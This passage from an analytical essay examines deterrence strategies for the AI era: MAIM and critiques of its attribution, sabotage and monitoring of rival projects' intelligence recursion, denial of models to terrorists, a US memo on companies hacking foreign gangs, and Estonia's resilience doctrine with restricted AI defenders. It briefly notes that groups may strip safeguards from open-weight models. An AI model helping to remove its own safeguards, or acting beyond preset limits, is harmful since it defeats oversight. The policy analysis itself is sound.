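According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM can't match nuclear deterrence in attribution or in the reliability of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards, because a state would sabotage a project when it saw a threat coming, without waiting for an attack. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a racing state even if that state would never learn who sabotaged it.

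The threat of sabotage can deter a government, since one that expects someone to ruin its AI project has a reason to hold back. But the saboteur also has to consider how the victim will respond. If the damage looks like an ordinary breakdown, as Stuxnet's did to Iranian engineers, the victim won't retaliate, but it won't feel threatened either. If the evidence clearly identifies a rival government, the victim may hit back, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. The saboteur therefore wants the victim to know that the project was sabotaged but be unable to prove who did it.

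This kind of deniability conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal that states escalate in steps, using limited sabotage to show growing concern. If talks fail, states use the sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. A government can't respond sensibly to such a warning without knowing who sent it, because it wouldn't know whom to negotiate with or whether stopping the project would end the attacks. The threat of sabotage alone may not need attribution, but the gradual escalation that is supposed to keep MAIM stable does. A saboteur could admit responsibility privately and deny it in public, which might be enough between two governments that talk regularly.

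Announcing a willingness to sabotage also makes false flags easier. If China had publicly threatened to disable American AI projects, investigators would suspect China when an American data centre failed. A third country could exploit that suspicion, and so could a group that opposed AI or wanted a war between the two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Under MAIM, states sabotage each other and small groups lack the means to do much. A capable small group could upset that arrangement by attacking one state's project in another's name.

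States may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". They think this could change if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The threat may therefore become believable only when little time is left to act on it.

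The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They expect international norms to shift toward this view as governments come to understand the danger. If that happened, a saboteur would have less need to hide what it had done. They concede that few people currently regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

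### Watching a rival's project

MAIM also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the original paper acknowledges. Abecassis considers the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. He also warns that intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this process would take months to years. They add that data centre inspections and checks on chip locations could support earlier red lines.

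Poor intelligence could also lead a state to attack too soon, as the RAND critics feared. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has started intelligence recursion. Spies would report it 90 percent of the time if it had happened and 10 percent if it hadn't. Only 32 percent of such reports would be true, so a state that attacked after every report would be wrong about two times in three.

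Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, because frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. The proposed inspections would also help, but they do not exist yet, and the minimal version of MAIM, which requires no treaty, would have to rely on spying.

The argument over red lines is less serious. Hendrycks and Khoja say vague ones can still deter, and note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. This is weak evidence, since such attacks may be rare for other reasons. Still, vague threats have often worked between governments that can ask each other what they mean.

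Deterring states and denying means to small groups also conflict inside an AI company. Weak security lets rival governments watch a project and sabotage it if necessary, but it also helps criminals steal the model's weights. In principle, a company could have defences that stop a gang but not a major intelligence service, though this will become harder as AI gives gangs better tools.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by attacking. MAIM, by contrast, tries to keep AI projects vulnerable so that nobody dares to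 race. The rideout strategy resembles a secure second strike, and it needs little attribution because a resilient industry can recover from sabotage by anyone. However, it would do less than MAIM to stop a state that was determined to race.

### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

Denying AI to terrorists requires no attribution. A chip exporter can refuse to supply an unknown buyer without proving what the buyer was planning, and a company that guards its model weights well keeps out both spies and gangs. Wrongly denying access is also less dangerous than striking the wrong country, and it mostly affects honest customers, such as a security researcher whose AI model refuses to help test a network.

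Chip controls work best against a group that wants to train its own model, because training requires a large data centre. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, which a group can rent. Guarding the weights of leading models helps until somebody releases the weights of a model that is nearly as good. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year on cyber tasks, which suggests that guarding weights gives defenders about that much time. After that, a group can download a similarly capable model and try to remove its safeguards.

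How much a six-month delay helps depends on what needs fixing. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine by Estonian officials and outside experts, points out that developers can test, repair and re-release browsers, mobile software and modern cloud services very quickly. Industrial controllers, medical devices and the old systems behind much of government and banking take much longer. Six months could be enough to find and fix the worst flaws in a browser, but a hospital may keep the same scanner for ten years. The delay also matters less for attacks that need more than a computer, such as releasing a pathogen, which still requires a laboratory and people who can work in it.

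A company that publishes an open-weight model is easy to find, unlike a terrorist who downloads it, and the company's government can regulate it. Governments could therefore press one another to keep the most dangerous models from being released, much as they have pressed states that host terrorist groups. Denying these models to small groups thus depends partly on bargaining with states. A single capable country outside the agreement could undo most of the effort, and a country that carries out cyberattacks might welcome wider access to the models because having more possible suspects would make its own attacks harder to attribute.

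### American companies against foreign gangs

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which President Trump signed in August 2026, lets vetted American companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies may spy on a group or damage its systems, but only under federal supervision. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law.

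The memorandum concentrates on disrupting criminals and contains little about deterring them. That is sensible for gangs that American police can't arrest, although earlier seizures of domains and botnets had mostly temporary effects. Weekly disruption might work better, because repeatedly rebuilding servers raises a gang's costs.

The approach still needs some attribution, because the government has to know which machines a gang uses and that the gang is foreign. But it doesn't have to prove that no state is involved. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor "wholly operated" under a government's direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. An executive order issued only five months before the memorandum had said that foreign states often support such crime, according to Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive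 order and strategy document* (2026).

The two documents can be reconciled, because a gang can have a state's support without being wholly under its direction. A contractor like QTFY's parent company could arguably count as a criminal group even if everyone knew who its main clients were. Treating proxies as criminal groups lets the United States act against them without waiting years for proof of sponsorship. But it leaves the sponsor unpunished, and a government that loses only a contractor's servers can hire another contractor.

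The presumption could also lead a company into a foreign intelligence service's network by mistake. Suppose officials are considering 100 groups, states secretly run 30 of them, and clear intelligence exists for 15 of those 30. Officials would exclude those 15, but 15 of the remaining 85 groups, or about 18 percent, would still be state units. A government that discovered the intrusion could fairly blame Washington, which would have approved it in writing. The limits on violence make such a mistake more like spying than an act of war. The procedures must also include checks with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies, one of which might recognise the group.

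Mistakes about machines are harder to guard against. A company must stop and report if an operation goes beyond its approved limits, for instance by hitting an American's computer. But if officials have approved the wrong target, the company can stay within those limits and still damage a clinic's hijacked router in another country. Companies may also sign commercial agreements with businesses that give them information about threats, and then propose operations based on that information, so they could have a financial reason to find a target. The government can require them to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they would forfeit if they broke their contracts.

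Written approval would suit an operation against servers that a gang has used for weeks, but it would be too slow against an AI agent already inside a hospital's network. Baldoni suggests that defensive agents could block connections, cancel credentials and isolate machines almost instantly on systems their owners control, within limits the government sets in advance, while entering an adversary's or a third country's systems would need the government's authorisation. A restricted AI defender could work under these rules without losing much speed where it matters most.

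### A declared threat to punish theft and sabotage

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI came first in the final ranking of importance, although it is listed as tenth in its chapter heading. Deterrence by punishment is central to the strategy. It wasn't among the ten most cost-effective priorities, partly because many government departments would have to agree on it and no office is currently responsible for it.

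The proposed strategy would have a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter public statement for rivals. It would link different kinds of attack to different levels of response, such as diplomatic measures and economic sanctions, without promising an exact penalty for each. Private companies own most of the leading models, and Gekker and colleagues worry that rivals don't know whether the government would respond to an attack on them.

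The strategy assumes the attacker is a state with something to lose, so it depends on attribution more than the other policies do. Gekker and colleagues believe the United States usually identifies the culprit in major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove publicly who was responsible. They want the government to decide in advance how it will act when the accused country denies responsibility. Such a plan could raise *w* when officials can't publish their evidence.

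The penalties may still be too small. If stolen weights save a rival $2 billion in research, even sanctions that are certain to follow have to cost it more than that to deter the theft. The limited sanctions after NotPetya suggest they might not cost enough. Sanctions also wouldn't recover a stolen model, because the thief can keep copies. Gekker and colleagues don't expect perfect deterrence and would be satisfied with fewer and less severe attacks.

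Milder responses such as sanctions make mistakes less harmful, because a government can lift them if it has blamed the wrong country. But a government with milder options may also be tempted to act on weaker evidence, which could encourage false flags and, as in Baliga and colleagues' model, weaken deterrence.

Proxies also make deterrence harder. A criminal could steal a model and sell it to a government that had never ordered the theft. A threat to punish only states that steal models might not cover that government, though the public statement could warn that knowingly buying stolen weights would bring the same penalties. If an activist stole the weights and published them online, there might be no state to punish.

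Gekker and colleagues also warn that publicly naming AI systems as vital assets could show rivals where the United States is vulnerable. Combining the strategy with MAIM would also be awkward, since the government would be threatening to punish others for the kind of sabotage it was prepared to commit. Governments already punish spying while doing it themselves, so the inconsistency wouldn't necessarily stop them. But it would leave rivals unsure whether Washington saw sabotage of a dangerous project as part of a stable balance or as an attack.

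### Estonia's plan to make attacks matter less

Estonia can't rely on punishing Russia by itself. In 2007 it suffered what Raieste and colleagues call the first national-scale cyberattack, and it has faced sustained campaigns from a much larger adversary ever since. Their doctrine, published in June 2026, is meant to make attacks "non-decisive", so that the country keeps working and the attacker gains too little to justify the effort.

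They assume the usual attacker wants a political result. In their account, a campaign against a democracy is meant to make the country look broken to its own citizens. The hostile state uses its own units for the hardest work, contractors for wider attacks, and criminals or activists for volume and noise. Each layer makes the state's role easier to deny. Investigators also have to decide whether a damaged cable, a power failure and a leaked document are parts of one campaign or unrelated events.

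Raieste and colleagues treat attribution in any incident as probabilistic and contested, so most of the doctrine works without it. The first step is to list the few functions that Estonia can't lose even for an hour, such as the population register, control of the electricity grid and payments between banks. Each needs a substitute that the country has tested. In 2017 a flaw in Estonian identity cards forced the government to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 of them. The country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were.

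Good fallbacks reduce *V*, the value of success, in the earlier inequality, where an attack is worth roughly *p* × *V* − *k*. An attack with a 50 percent chance of gaining 100 at a cost of 5 is worth 45. If a tested fallback cuts the gain to 10, the attack is worth nothing, whether the attacker is a Russian officer, a contractor or a teenager. But if AI then reduces the cost of an attempt from 5 to 1, the attack is worth 4, so fallbacks alone may not deter an attacker with cheap tools. The doctrine therefore also requires minimum security standards to make break-ins harder. A regulator could suspend an unsafe service or switch it to its fallback, much as an aviation authority can ground aircraft.

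It gives AI a role close to that of a restricted defender. Within rules set in advance, AI could contain minor incidents without waiting for a human, but only on systems inside Estonia's jurisdiction. Courts could review its decisions afterwards, and any action across borders would go through allies. These limits suit a defender that may not know who is attacking. The most likely mistake would hurt Estonians, for instance if the AI cut off a hospital because of a false alarm. That would be serious, but engineers could reverse it, and it wouldn't start a conflict with the wrong country.

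Raieste and colleagues still recommend punishing attackers through joint attribution, sanctions and operations against criminal infrastructure, and argue that these measures have a real effect only when several countries act together. Proxies and false flags would complicate those responses, and a hostile state can keep each incident too small or too ambiguous for its victims' allies to agree on an answer. But Estonia could wait for better evidence, because its essential services would already be running again.

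The doctrine should work less well against attackers who aren't interested in politics. A ransomware gang loses its leverage when a hospital quickly restores its records, but it may still be able to sell the patients' data. A sect that wants mass death wouldn't care whether citizens still trusted their government. The doctrine also deals with attacks on computer systems, and its fallbacks depend on a country being able to replace its losses within hours or days. A country defending against a pathogen would have to rely more on stopping the group before the release and on limiting the spread afterwards.
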